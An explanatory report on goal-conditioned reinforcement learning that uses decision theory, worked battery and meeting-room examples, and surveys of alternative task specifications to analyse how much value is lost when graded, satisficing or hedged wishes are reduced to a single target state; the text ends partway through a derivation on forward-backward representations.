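# The alignment costs of reducing graded or hedged wishes to a single target state

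## What is a target state, and which wishes does it fail to carry?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an AI agent so that a user can later set it a task by naming one state of the world for it to reach. That state is the target state, though many papers call it a goal state. Researchers mostly use the method for simulated robots, mazes and games, and part of its appeal is that one trained agent can reach many different targets. But people's wishes often don't specify a single state. Whether reducing a looser wish to one target does harm is a question about alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its users actually want.

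Suppose a user asks an assistant to prepare a room for a three o'clock meeting that between eight and fourteen people may attend. A few extra chairs are a small nuisance, one chair too few is worse, and two too few is worse still. The user's preference about chairs is graded, meaning that outcomes are better or worse by degrees. Once there is enough drinking water for everyone, the user does not want the assistant to spend more time on it. This is a satisficing preference, because any outcome that meets the standard will do. The user also does not know whether the speaker will show slides or draw on the whiteboard, which the screen covers when lowered, and so wants both to remain possible. This is a hedged preference, a wish spread over several possible goals because the user is unsure which is right or wants protection if one fails.

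Now suppose the same person can communicate only by submitting a picture of the finished room. The picture has to show a specific number of chairs, say twelve, a screen that is either up or down, and a jug of water at one particular spot on the table. The assistant can't tell from the picture that eleven chairs would be nearly as good, that the jug could stand anywhere, or that twelve was a guess. A careful user can preserve some of the hedge by doing the planning herself and photographing eight chairs round the table with six more stacked against the wall. But the picture doesn't show why the six chairs are there, so if a message arrives at two o'clock that all fourteen people are coming, an assistant working from the picture alone leaves them stacked. In this report, collapse means replacing a graded, satisficing or hedged preference with one target state.

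The room is an invented example, but in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues trained real agents whose goals were images of the situation to bring about, in Atari games and other settings.

### How an agent learns to reach targets

A state is a description of the agent's world at one moment, such as where each chair stands and whether the screen is down. An action is something the agent can do that may change the state, and a policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is, and the agent learns a policy that earns a high total. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 at the start if it arrives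 after ten steps, and about 0.37 if it arrives after a hundred.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function stays the same and the agent learns one task. The policy of a goal-conditioned agent has two inputs, the current state s and the target state g, and the reward depends on both:

r(s, g) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

Where positions vary continuously, an exact match hardly ever happens, so designers allow a tolerance and give the reward of 1 whenever s is within a small distance of g. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and counted a pushed box as delivered if it ended less than 7 cm from its target. They allowed 20 cm for a puck that the arm had to hit and let slide.

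If the episode ends on arrival, an agent that arrives after T steps receives γ^T in total, and one that never arrives receives nothing. The best policy is the one with the highest expected γ^T, which depends only on how likely the agent is to arrive and how soon. Nothing else about the journey or the room affects the total. A room with eleven of the twelve chairs in place scores 0, the same as a room with no chairs or a room on fire. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead gave a reward of −1 at every step short of the target and 0 once there. The total up to arrival is then −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is an increasing linear function of γ^T, so both versions rank policies in the same order.

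An untrained agent almost never receives such a reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of switches, where each action flips one switch and the target is a particular pattern. A row of forty switches has more than a trillion possible patterns. A standard learning algorithm succeeded only on rows of up to 13 switches.

Their remedy was relabelling. When the agent tries for a target and ends up somewhere else, the training program stores the attempt as it happened. It also stores a copy in which it replaces the target with a state the agent did reach and recalculates the rewards, so that the attempt counts as a success. This is legitimate because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. They compare it to a hockey shot that misses the net to the right but would have been good if the net had been further right. With relabelling,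 the same algorithm easily solved rows of up to 50 switches, and the robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects to chosen places. An otherwise identical learner without relabelling solved none of the three arm tasks. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example: a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist also shows the way to the dentist.

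Relabelling works because any state can serve as a target, whether or not anybody would want it. If the agent accidentally knocks over a stack of chairs, the relabelled record becomes an example of how to knock over a stack of chairs. The agent learns a lot from the training data about how to get from one state to another, but not which states are worth reaching. The user has to supply that information afterwards, through the target.

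### Why designers like target states

That division of labour is deliberate. In reward-free pretraining, the agent learns how its world works and how to get around in it before anyone gives it a task or a reward. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for such agents, describes the aim as learning to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps, using only recorded behaviour without rewards. It compares this to the training of language models, which learn to predict text in bulk and adapt to particular jobs later. Warde-Farley and colleagues had a similar motive, since in their view an agent that can get to any reachable state has mastered its environment. The hope is that the agent can then take on a new task with no practice, a problem Jeen (2024) studies in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. A target state is the simplest way to give a pretrained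 agent its task, but there are others. The agents in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), for example, work out their task from examples labelled with rewards.

Park and colleagues make the target a complete state rather than a part of one, such as the agent's position, so that nobody has to decide which features matter. Even a complete target leaves out whatever happens before the agent reaches it and whatever the agent's sensors do not record. It also fixes many details the user has no wish about, such as the position of the jug.

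Specifying a target state is practical because nobody has to write a reward function. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to earlier work on stacking one brick on another, which needed a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms. They also tried replacing their all-or-nothing reward with several based on the object's distance from the target. The arm then failed at every task, with or without relabelling, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box, apparently because clumsy pushes reduced its reward. This is decent evidence that simple graded signals can be hard to learn from. It is less relevant to what users want, because those rewards measured progress towards a single point, while a graded preference ranks many possible end points.

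Checking success is also easy, at least when a state is a list of coordinates. Park and colleagues give each task five pairs of start and target states and report how often the agent reaches the target. These tests are still in use. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares thirteen methods on them, and overall scores on one large maze range from 4 to 71. Checking is harder when states are images. In a plain comparison of pixels, for example, afternoon sun on the meeting table would count as a miss. Warde-Farley and colleagues expected visual similarity to fail in complex surroundings, where appearance varies for reasons unrelated to the goal, so they had the agent learn its own measure of similarity.

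The idea goes back to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), in which Kaelbling wanted an agent that could cope when its goal changed. Her later paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, uses the example of a delivery robot and describes the restricted problem of "goals of achievement", where the reward is positive at the goal and zero everywhere else. Her method already used each step to update what the agent knew about every goal, not just the one it was pursuing. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) then trained a single network to estimate the value of any state for any goal, including goals not seen in training. Their definition of a goal allowed for regions, sets of states and arbitrary rewards. They used single states in most of their experiments as the simple case, and said they were side-stepping the question of where goals come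 from. Hindsight relabelling followed in 2017 and, according to Matthews and colleagues, became the ubiquitous way to relabel when the reward is all or nothing.

### Two meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean a target state, which an agent heads for, or a measure of success, by which someone judges how well things have gone. A reward function is the technical version of such a measure. For the meeting room, the measure might be how many people can sit, see and drink, minus the trouble of arranging it. Given that measure and the facts of the day (how many chairs the building has, who has accepted), a competent assistant can work out a target, and can work out another if the facts change. Nobody can work out the user's measure from the target, because a great many different measures would have led to the same picture of twelve chairs. Goal-conditioned training conflates the two meanings,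 because the designers build the measure out of the target, which gives it only two values.

Researchers noticed this limitation in planning programs, an older kind of AI system that searches for a sequence of actions to make some condition true, before anyone trained networks this way. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) objected that goals draw "crude binary distinctions". A goal gives no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve it, or for choosing a plan when none can achieve it. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and some are worse than some outcomes without bananas.

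They proposed keeping goals but reading them as a weaker claim, that having bananas is at least as good as not having them when everything else is equal. Under this reading, a goal is a true but partial report of what someone prefers, and a useful shortcut when working with the full preference would take a lot of computation. They also observed that a goal in a planning program both marks a state as desirable and commits the program to pursuing it. Someone who submits a picture of the room may mean only the first, that the room would be nice that way.

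The section *Preference* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* separates goals from richer preferences in much the same way. That Sam should have coffee is a goal, whereas how much mess Sam will put up with for better coffee is a trade-off and needs more than a yes or no. Matthews and colleagues make a narrower complaint within the goal-conditioned literature. People want agents to "wash up the dishes", which many different final states would satisfy, but methods that assume each state achieves exactly one goal cannot handle this natively. They therefore allow goals that many states can meet, which helps with satisficing wishes but not, by itself, with wishes that come in degrees.

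### The argument in steps

No single published work seems to make the whole case against collapse. The following version combines arguments from the works above, with inference filling the gaps.

1. People's wishes are often graded, satisficing or hedged. Wellman and Doyle go further and hold that most planning situations, if not all, involve a diversity of objectives.
2. A goal-conditioned agent takes one target state as its instruction. This is how Park and colleagues define the problem.
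3. The user of such an agent must therefore collapse the wish into one state before the agent starts. This follows from steps 1 and 2.
4. Under the usual reward the target scores 1 and every other state scores 0, however close that other state comes to what the user wanted. This is the definition that Schaul and colleagues used, and a tolerance only widens the point into a small region.
5. An agent that maximises this reward pursues the target single-mindedly. It will give up anything that the reward does not count in exchange for a slightly surer or earlier arrival. This is an inference from step 4, though the monkey with its bananas comes close to it.
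6. Three costs follow. One is over-commitment: the agent spends more, risks more or persists longer than the user's full preference would justify. Another is neglect of omitted variables, the features of the world that the user cares about and the target does not mention. The last is brittleness, when a target that is slightly wrong leads to an outcome that is much worse.
7. In practice these costs are large enough that users would do better with an agent that accepts a fuller statement of the wish.

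Some steps are less secure than others. Step 2 describes a design choice, and the broad 2015 definition of a goal suggests that designers could have chosen otherwise. Step 5 overreaches if it means that the agent is indifferent to everything about how it reaches the target, because discounting rewards faster arrival, and in a maze quick and reliable arrival may be all that anyone wants. Step 5 also infers what a trained network will do from what the reward favours, and the two can differ when training goes badly. Step 7 depends on quantities that no definition can supply, such as how much value is lost when a range of acceptable outcomes is reduced to a single one.

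## How much is lost when a range of acceptable outcomes becomes one target?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, provides a way to measure what a single target leaves out. Decision theorists usually describe a person's wishes with a utility function U, which gives each outcome x a number U(x) for how much the person wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a plan's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

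Anyone who maximises expected utility is also choosing as if to have the best chance of meeting a target whose position is uncertain. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) proved this for gambles with known probabilities. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended it to cases where people have to judge the probabilities themselves, starting from Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice. If a person obeys these axioms, nobody can tell from her choices whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

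### Utility as the chance of meeting an uncertain target

Bordley and LiCalzi observe that government contractors often work to exact specifications, while commercial firms usually have to treat their customers' requirements as uncertain. In a hypothetical commercial case, a firm is designing a battery for a customer who hasn't said how long it must last. The firm thinks the requirement, T, is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 hours. An 80-hour battery would meet three of those five requirements, so it has a 0.6 chance of satisfying the customer. A 60-hour battery has a 0.2 chance, and a 100-hour battery is sure to be enough.

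Now suppose that the customer has no cut-off, and that every extra ten hours between 50 and 100 is worth the same to her. If 50 hours has a utility of 0 and 100 hours a utility of 1, then 80 hours has a utility of 0.6. These are the same numbers as before, and the firm should rank its possible designs in the same order in both cases. The general rule is

U(x) = P(T ≤ x),

so the utility of an outcome is the probability that the target is no higher than that outcome.

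The proof is short. A utility function has no natural units, so one can rescale it to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best without changing how it ranks plans. It then rises from 0 to 1 and never falls as outcomes improve. Given a mild continuity condition, any function like that is the cumulative distribution function of some random quantity T, meaning that it gives the probability that T is at most x. If the outcome X of a plan is statistically independent of T, then

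P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) · P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) · U(x),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes. The left-hand side is the chance that the plan meets the target, and the right-hand side is its expected utility. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, puts it even more simply. Both procedures multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight and add up the results, and they differ only in what they call the weight.

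Castagnoli and Li Calzi extend the result to arbitrary prizes, so the outcomes don't have to be quantities. "Meeting the target" then means being at least as good as the target in the person's own ranking. This matters for the meeting room in the previous section, where a thirteenth chair may be a small nuisance.

T is harder to interpret when nobody has a cut-off in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three readings. In one, the person wants to judge gambles by their chance of clearing a threshold but isn't sure where it lies, so they average over the possibilities. They admit that none of the three readings seems completely convincing. This hardly matters for measuring the loss from collapse, because the equation holds whether or not T is psychologically real. The equation also puts the three kinds of wish into one notation. A satisficing preference has T at a single known value, a graded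 preference behaves as if T were spread over many values, and with a hedged preference the user really is unsure what T is.

The shape of T's distribution reflects how cautious the user is as well as which outcomes she likes. Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out that a risk-averse person behaves as if low targets were the most likely, so most of the chance of success comes from the first few units of whatever is at stake.

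### The target has to be independent of the outcome

The proof relies on T and X being independent, and sometimes they aren't. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two share portfolios that can both return the same percentage, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. An investor who needs a certain purchasing power should value that return differently in the two cases, but a fixed U(x) assigns it the same value in both.

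The meeting room has the same problem. Suppose the target is the number of people who turn up, every number from eight to fourteen is equally likely, and spare chairs don't matter. Twelve chairs are enough in five cases out of seven, so U(12) = 5/7. An assistant who waits for the two o'clock message and then sets out exactly the right number will always succeed. But the expected utility of this policy under the fixed U is only 4/7, because U(8) is 1/7 even when eight people come.

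Bordley and LiCalzi have two remedies. One is to recode the problem, for example by stating both the return and the target after inflation. The other is to give each circumstance its own target, so that the chance of success becomes

P(X ≥ T) = P(X ≥ T_H | H) · P(H) + P(X ≥ T_L | L) · P(L),

where H and L are high and low inflation. Dependence of this kind isn't rare. According to *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, targets and performance "often are dependent" in practice. Its example of a target is the best that competing products achieve, for a company developing a new one. In the rest of this section T is independent of the outcome, which is the simpler case and also the one in which a fixed utility function tells the whole story.

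### Collapse turns a graded utility into a single step

Collapse replaces the distribution of T with one value, t. Before collapse, the battery's utility function rises from 0 to 1 in five steps of 0.2. Afterwards it rises in a single step at t, so every outcome below t is worth 0 and every outcome from t upwards is worth 1. LiCalzi notes that when a person's target is known, each outcome can naturally be called good or bad.

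Suppose the firm has two plans. Plan A is certain to yield a battery that lasts 80 hours. Plan B uses a new chemistry that has an even chance of working, and yields 100 hours if it works and 50 if it doesn't. Plan A scores 0.6 and plan B scores 0.5, so the firm should choose A. But to keep things simple, a manager tells the engineers that the target is 90 hours. Plan A now scores 0 and plan B still scores 0.5, so engineers who care only about the target will choose B.

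A target of 60 hours avoids that mistake, but it gives the same score of 1 to a battery certain to last 60 hours and one certain to last 80, although they are worth 0.2 and 0.6. The engineers might still build the better one out of professional pride, but the target gives them no reason to.

This kind of gambling is well known in finance. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) considers an investor with a fixed budget who wants the best possible chance of reaching a target level of wealth, and calls the result "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". Wealth above the target doesn't improve the investor's chance of success, and any shortfall is as bad as losing everything. The investor therefore does best to aim for exactly the target in as many possible futures as the budget will cover, and for nothing in the rest.

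The definitions also put a ceiling on the loss. The derivation here is new, though it uses only the equation above. Suppose the agent's plan meets the target t with probability q, and no other plan has a better chance. Its expected utility is at least q · U(t). Another plan, which meets the target with some probability p no greater than q, has an expected utility of at most p + (1 − p) · U(t⁻), where U(t⁻) is the utility of just missing. The agent's loss from not choosing that other plan is therefore at most

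p · (1 − U(t)) + (1 − p) · U(t⁻),

which can't exceed the larger of 1 − U(t) and U(t⁻). These two quantities are the probability that the real requirement is higher than the named target and the probability that it is lower.

For the battery, naming 80 hours therefore risks a loss of at most 0.4, naming 70 or 90 at most 0.6, and naming 60 or 100 at most 0.8. The actual loss can come arbitrarily close to these limits. For example, an agent with a target of 90 would give up a design certain to last 80 hours for one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting 90 and otherwise lasts 50, which loses almost all of the 0.6. A firm that is 95 per cent sure of the requirement risks at most 0.05 by naming it, because collapse loses little when the wish was already close to a single target. A user who has to name one target limits the worst-case loss by naming one in the middle of the range.

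### When the target is one exact state

So far, "90" has meant "at least 90", but the agents in the previous section have to hit the target state itself, so overshooting counts as a miss. If the battery had to last exactly 90 hours, plans A and B would both score 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. With a tolerance of ten hours in each direction, 80 and 100 would both count as successes, and the agent would rightly choose A. But choosing the right tolerance already requires information about the graded preference.

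Many states, such as the possible layouts of a room, don't lie on a scale at all. Any reward function over a finite number of states is nevertheless a combination of target rewards. Write 1[s = g] for the all-or-nothing reward with target g. Then

r(s) = Σ r(g) · 1[s = g],

where the sum runs over every state g. In any state s exactly one of the terms 1[s = g] equals 1, and its weight is the reward for that state. This is no more than bookkeeping, but it makes the effect of collapse easy to see, since an exact target keeps one term of the sum and drops the rest. If the user cares only about the final state, shifting and rescaling the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking of plans. The weights are then a target distribution, a set of weights over many possible targets.

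Suppose three layouts of the meeting room are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to the user. An agent with only the first layout as its target will prefer a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the worst to the certainty of the second. It accepts an expected value of 0.5 when 0.9 was available, because the target leaves out the user's view that the second layout is almost as good as the first.

An agent benefits from a target distribution only if it weighs all the possible targets together before acting, rather than drawing one at random and pursuing it. In the battery example, an agent that drew one target would choose plan A after drawing 60, 70 or 80, and plan B after drawing 90 or 100. Its expected score would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, which is worse than choosing A every time.

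### When one target does no harm

A similar bound shows when collapse is harmless. Let the target be the best state, worth 1, and let r₂ be the value of the second-best state and 0 the value of the worst. Suppose the agent's plan reaches the target with probability q, the highest probability available. The best that any rival plan could do is reach the target equally often and the second-best state the rest of the time. The agent therefore loses at most

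(1 − q) · r₂.

When q is 1, the agent is sure to get the best outcome, so the loss is zero whatever the user thinks of the other states. A ranking of those states matters only when the agent has to gamble or settle for something less, and if q is 0.99 this happens so rarely that the loss is at most 0.01.

Reducing a range of acceptable outcomes to one target is therefore harmless when outcomes are certain, the user knows which state is best, the agent can reach it, and it doesn't matter how the agent gets there or what it uses or damages on the way. The maze tests that Park and colleagues use come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since only arrival counts. The meeting room fits them less well, because the user doesn't know at noon which layout will be best at three and probably cares whether the assistant scratches the floor while arranging it.

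If the agent can't reach the target state, knowing the outcome of each option doesn't help it choose between them. Suppose the target is 100 hours and the only options are a certain 60 and a certain 80. Both score 0. Wellman and Doyle made this complaint about goals in planning programs.

Discounting can also spoil an otherwise harmless target. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that has a 95 per cent chance of arriving after ten steps scores about 0.86, and a route that is certain to arrive after fifty scores about 0.61, so the agent takes the risky route. That suits an equally impatient user, but one who needs the room ready by three o'clock and doesn't mind how early would prefer the certain route.

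A contractor's preference for an exact specification survives being reduced to one target because its utility function already has only one step. A satisficing preference also survives if the agent reads the target as "at least this good", but not if the target is one exact state, because the agent will reject all the other outcomes that would have been good enough.

### Can a well-chosen target avoid the loss?

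The manager in the battery example chose a bad target, and the engineers would have chosen plan A if she had said 80 hours. But a better target doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the firm also has a plan C, which yields 100 hours with probability 0.45, 80 hours with probability 0.45 and 50 hours with probability 0.1.

| Plan | Chance of meeting a target of 60, 70 or 80 | Chance of meeting a target of 90 or 100 | Expected utility |
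|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B: 100 or 50, equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C: 100, 80 or 50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Plan C is clearly the best, but no target will make the engineers choose it. Any target above 50 and up to 80 leads to A, and any above 80 and up to 100 leads to B. At any other target, all three plans tie. Plan C does well at every level of the requirement but isn't the best at any, and an agent with one target considers only one level.

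Even when a target works for the plans being considered today, it won't work for every set of plans. Two utility functions rank all gambles identically only if one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. A function with a single step can't be such a copy of one with several, so whichever target the user names, the agent will put some pair of gambles in the wrong order.

Abbas and Matheson (2005), in *Normative target-based decision making*, developed a more sophisticated version of the reply. They introduced the aspiration equivalent, a target chosen so that the probability of exceeding it equals the expected utility of the plan. If F(x) is the probability that the plan's outcome is at most x, the aspiration equivalent x̂ is the solution of

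1 − F(x̂) = E[U(X)].

In Abbas and Matheson's *Utility - Probability Duality*, a cautious decision maker faces a gamble that pays between $0 and $200, with amounts near $100 the most likely. The expected utility is about 0.90, so the aspiration equivalent is roughly $45, the amount that the gamble has about a 90 per cent chance of exceeding.

Abbas and Matheson had company management in mind. Executives often give managers fixed targets, and a manager rewarded for meeting a target will tend to maximise the chance of meeting it, which is often not what the executive would have chosen. If each option has its own aspiration equivalent as its target, a manager who picks the option most likely to meet its target also picks the one with the highest expected utility for the executive, which Abbas and Matheson call a win-win situation.

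This scheme doesn't justify using a single target state, however, because each plan has a different target. The right-hand side of the equation is the plan's expected utility, so whoever calculates the target must already have the full utility function and a forecast for that plan, and could use them to rank the plans directly. The definition also assumes that F is continuous and increasing, which isn't true of plans with only a few possible results. Plan A meets any target with probability 0 or 1, so no target gives it a score of 0.6. For plan B, every target above 50 and up to 100 gives the required 0.5.

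Abbas and Matheson show that one target can carry more information than it seems to. In their example, a project manager has a revenue target of $3 million, then finds an alternative that is almost certain to bring in more. They assume that the executive set the original target as an aspiration equivalent, and that her utility function has a particular exponential form in which only her risk aversion is unknown. They can then work out her risk aversion from the old target and the old forecast, and use it to calculate a new target of $4.1 million. This works only because the manager treats the target as evidence about what the executive wants, whereas an ordinary goal-conditioned agent would keep aiming for $3 million.

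Later work from the same group suggests that setting targets well takes deliberate effort. In *Effective utility functions induced by organizational target-based incentives*, Abbas, Matheson and Bordley (2009) found that many target-based incentives induce S-shaped utility functions, which make people seek risk below some point and avoid it above. They also showed how an organisation can set targets that lead people to maximise expected utility instead.

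### Wishes about several things at once

A battery has a price and a weight as well as a lifetime. Bordley and LiCalzi handle such cases by letting A be the set of all outcomes that count as success. For a house, A might contain every house that either has a reasonable price or has both a satisfactory location and adequate facilities. An exact target state reduces A to a single point. Bordley and LiCalzi compare their way of defining success to reliability engineers' diagrams of which combinations of faulty parts will stop a machine. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* develops the same analogy and finds the target-based approach more natural than the usual one for some classes of decision.

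Separate targets for each attribute cannot represent every utility function. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2006) shows that some utility functions over several attributes are not cumulative distribution functions, and that some have no target-oriented form at all. Certain well-known classes of utility function can be written in both forms. The earlier equivalence still holds if the user ranks whole outcomes from worst to best, but the user must settle every trade-off between the attributes before ranking them.

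A small case shows how the cumulative form fails. Suppose the meeting needs a screen or a whiteboard, and having both is no better than having one. The utility is 0 with neither and 1 otherwise. If this utility were the joint probability of meeting a target for screens and a target for whiteboards, the probability that both targets lie between "absent" and "present" would be

U(both) − U(screen only) − U(whiteboard only) + U(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1,

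and a probability can't be negative.

A target-oriented form is less restrictive, because utility can depend in any way on which targets an outcome meets. It can represent the screen and whiteboard example, where meeting either target is enough. But suppose meeting only the first of two targets has utility k₁, meeting only the second has utility k₂, and meeting both has utility 1. The same four-term calculation then always gives (1 − k₁ − k₂) times a probability, so its sign can't change from one range of outcomes to another. This means no pair of uncertain targets can represent the preference of a user for whom two attributes substitute for each other at low levels and reinforce each other at high levels.

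Using more than one target can reduce the loss. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, consider preferences under which more is never worse and a blend of two plans is at least as good as the worse one. They show how to rebuild any such preference, given a technical continuity condition, from a continuum of targets, one for each level of satisfaction. Each target has its own measure of the risk of falling short, and the construction starts from the full preference.

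## Do agents pretrained without rewards really require a single target state?

Some agents pretrained without rewards require a single target state, but reward-free pretraining doesn't make this necessary. In the first section's argument, the user has to reduce her wish to one state before the agent starts. That is true if a target state is the agent's only input, but other pretrained agents accept a set of states, a probability distribution, a reward function, or an objective that isn't a sum of rewards.

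*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) organises the methods that let a pretrained agent take on new tasks without practice. In its scheme, a goal-conditioned agent's task space is the same as its state space, so the agent has exactly one possible instruction per state. If the meeting room can hold anything from no chairs to twenty, with the screen up or down, the user has 42 instructions to choose from, although there are infinitely many possible reward functions over those 42 states.

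| What the user supplies | Meeting-room example | Wishes it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One state | A picture of the finished room | A wish for that exact room |
| A set of states | Any room with enough water for everyone | Satisficing |
| A probability distribution over states | About twelve chairs, with the jug anywhere | Some graded wishes |
| A reward function | A score for every possible room | Graded, satisficing and many hedged wishes |
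| An objective for the agent's whole pattern of visits | Use both layouts equally often | Wishes about variety or balance |

### Goals that many states satisfy

Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode. The agents never see the same observation twice, so a picture of a target state would be useless. Their goals are conditions, such as standing next to a tree, holding five pieces of wood or reaching the fifth level of a dungeon. The full game has 512 of these goals and a simpler version has 136. A program checks each goal from what the agent can see, and the agent learns about all of them from every step. On the full set, this ran only 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling each step with every goal in turn was a further 264 times slower.

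Conditions suit satisficing wishes, provided that the right condition is on the list of goals. In this benchmark, holding four pieces of wood and holding five are mutually exclusive goals, so a user who wants at least five has to name an exact amount. This is itself a small reduction of the wish to a single target. The designers could easily have included "at least five", but only before training, because the method needs a finite list of goals.

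Some goals depend on the order of events. A user might want the floor mopped before the chairs go out, and a picture of the finished room can't show that order. Matthews and colleagues mention separate work on goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. A program can turn many such statements into an automaton, which moves between a few internal states as events happen. For the mopping example, the automaton would start in "not mopped", move to "mopped" when the floor is clean, and move to "failed" if a chair arrives first. If the agent can see the automaton's state as well as the room, a reward can depend on what has already happened. An agent that finished pretraining before anyone wrote the automaton has never had that extra input, so the user may have to break the job into stages and give a new instruction at each one.

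### Goals as probability distributions

*DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) lets the user specify a task as a probability distribution over states. In its motivating example, a robot packs items into a box. The task depends on where the items are relative to the box, which no single target state captures. The agent's reward in each state is the logarithm of that state's probability. A single target is the extreme case in which one state has all the probability, while spreading the probability evenly over every position of the jug means ignoring the jug.

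In principle, this covers any reward that depends only on the state. For a reward function r, take the distribution

p(s) = e^r(s) / Σ e^r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states. Then log p(s) equals r(s) minus a constant. As long as every episode lasts equally long, subtracting the same constant at each step doesn't change which policy is best.

The logarithm makes these distributions different from the target distributions in the previous section, where a state's weight was its reward. Suppose a user thinks that layout A is right with probability 0.69, layout B with probability 0.30 and layout C with probability 0.01. The agent can either get B for certain or accept an even chance of A or C. The gamble has a 0.35 probability of producing the right layout, compared with 0.30 for B. But an agent that received these beliefs as its goal distribution would choose B, because the average log-probability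 is −1.20 for B and −2.49 for the gamble. A user with a hedged preference has to convert her beliefs into rewards before she enters them.

A table of probabilities for every possible state would be far too long to feed to a network. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore tried three families of distributions with short descriptions. The simplest is the Gaussian, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, for which the reward is

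r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The reward falls with the square of the distance from μ. The matrix determines how fast it falls in each direction and which features should vary together, such as the positions of the items and the box. This can express some graded preferences, but it penalises a spare chair as heavily as a missing one, which isn't what the user of the meeting room wants. They also tried a mixture of four Gaussians, for tasks with several separate good outcomes, and a Gaussian over the compressed codes that a neural network learns from images.

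They fitted each distribution to between 30 and 50 examples of states in which the task was complete, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. In another, the agent had to take an object to any one of four places, and in a third, it had to move the arm's hand to a fixed position using only images. According to their learning curves, the new agent often did as well as one that received the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognise the example states and uses the classifier's output as a reward. VICE often learned nothing, possibly because its designers had developed it with hundreds or thousands of examples.

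Nasiriany and colleagues also tested longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box, with a separate goal distribution for each block. Their agent completed clearly more of the sub-tasks than VICE or an agent trained with hindsight relabelling. The comparison with the relabelling agent is weak evidence that the distributions themselves helped, because that agent aimed directly for the final state and never received the examples of finished sub-tasks. An agent that pursued one target state per block would have been a fairer comparison.

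### How one agent can take either a target or a whole reward function

Forward-backward representations, a method that also dates from 2021, let a user enter any reward over states after training has finished. The method starts from the successor measure, which records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

M^π(s, s⁺) = E[ Σ γ^t · 1[s_t = s⁺] ],

where the agent starts in s and follows the policy π, and the sum runs over the time steps t. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a policy takes the agent from the hall to the meeting room in one step and keeps it there. The hall then counts 1 and the room counts 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

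The successor measure depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on any reward. Given a reward function, the value of the policy is

V^π(s) = Σ M^π(s, s⁺) · r(s⁺),

where the sum runs over the states s⁺. If each step in the room is worth 0.5 and the hall is worth nothing, this policy is worth 4.5 from the hall. If the reward is 1 at a single target g and 0 elsewhere, the value is simply M^π(s, g).

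Storing the successor measure for every policy would be impractical. In a grid of 104 squares with four possible moves, keeping separate entries for each first move takes 104 × 4 × 104 = 43,264 numbers for one policy alone. The method therefore learns two functions, F and B, which each output a list of d numbers, and approximates the measure by their product:

M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s⁺) · ρ(s⁺).

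Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of the training data in state s⁺, and z is a task vector, also of d numbers, that picks out one policy from a whole family. F describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. B describes a state as a destination. Substituting this product into the formula for value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ Σ ρ(s⁺) B(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z)ᵀ z, if z = E[r(s)B(s)],

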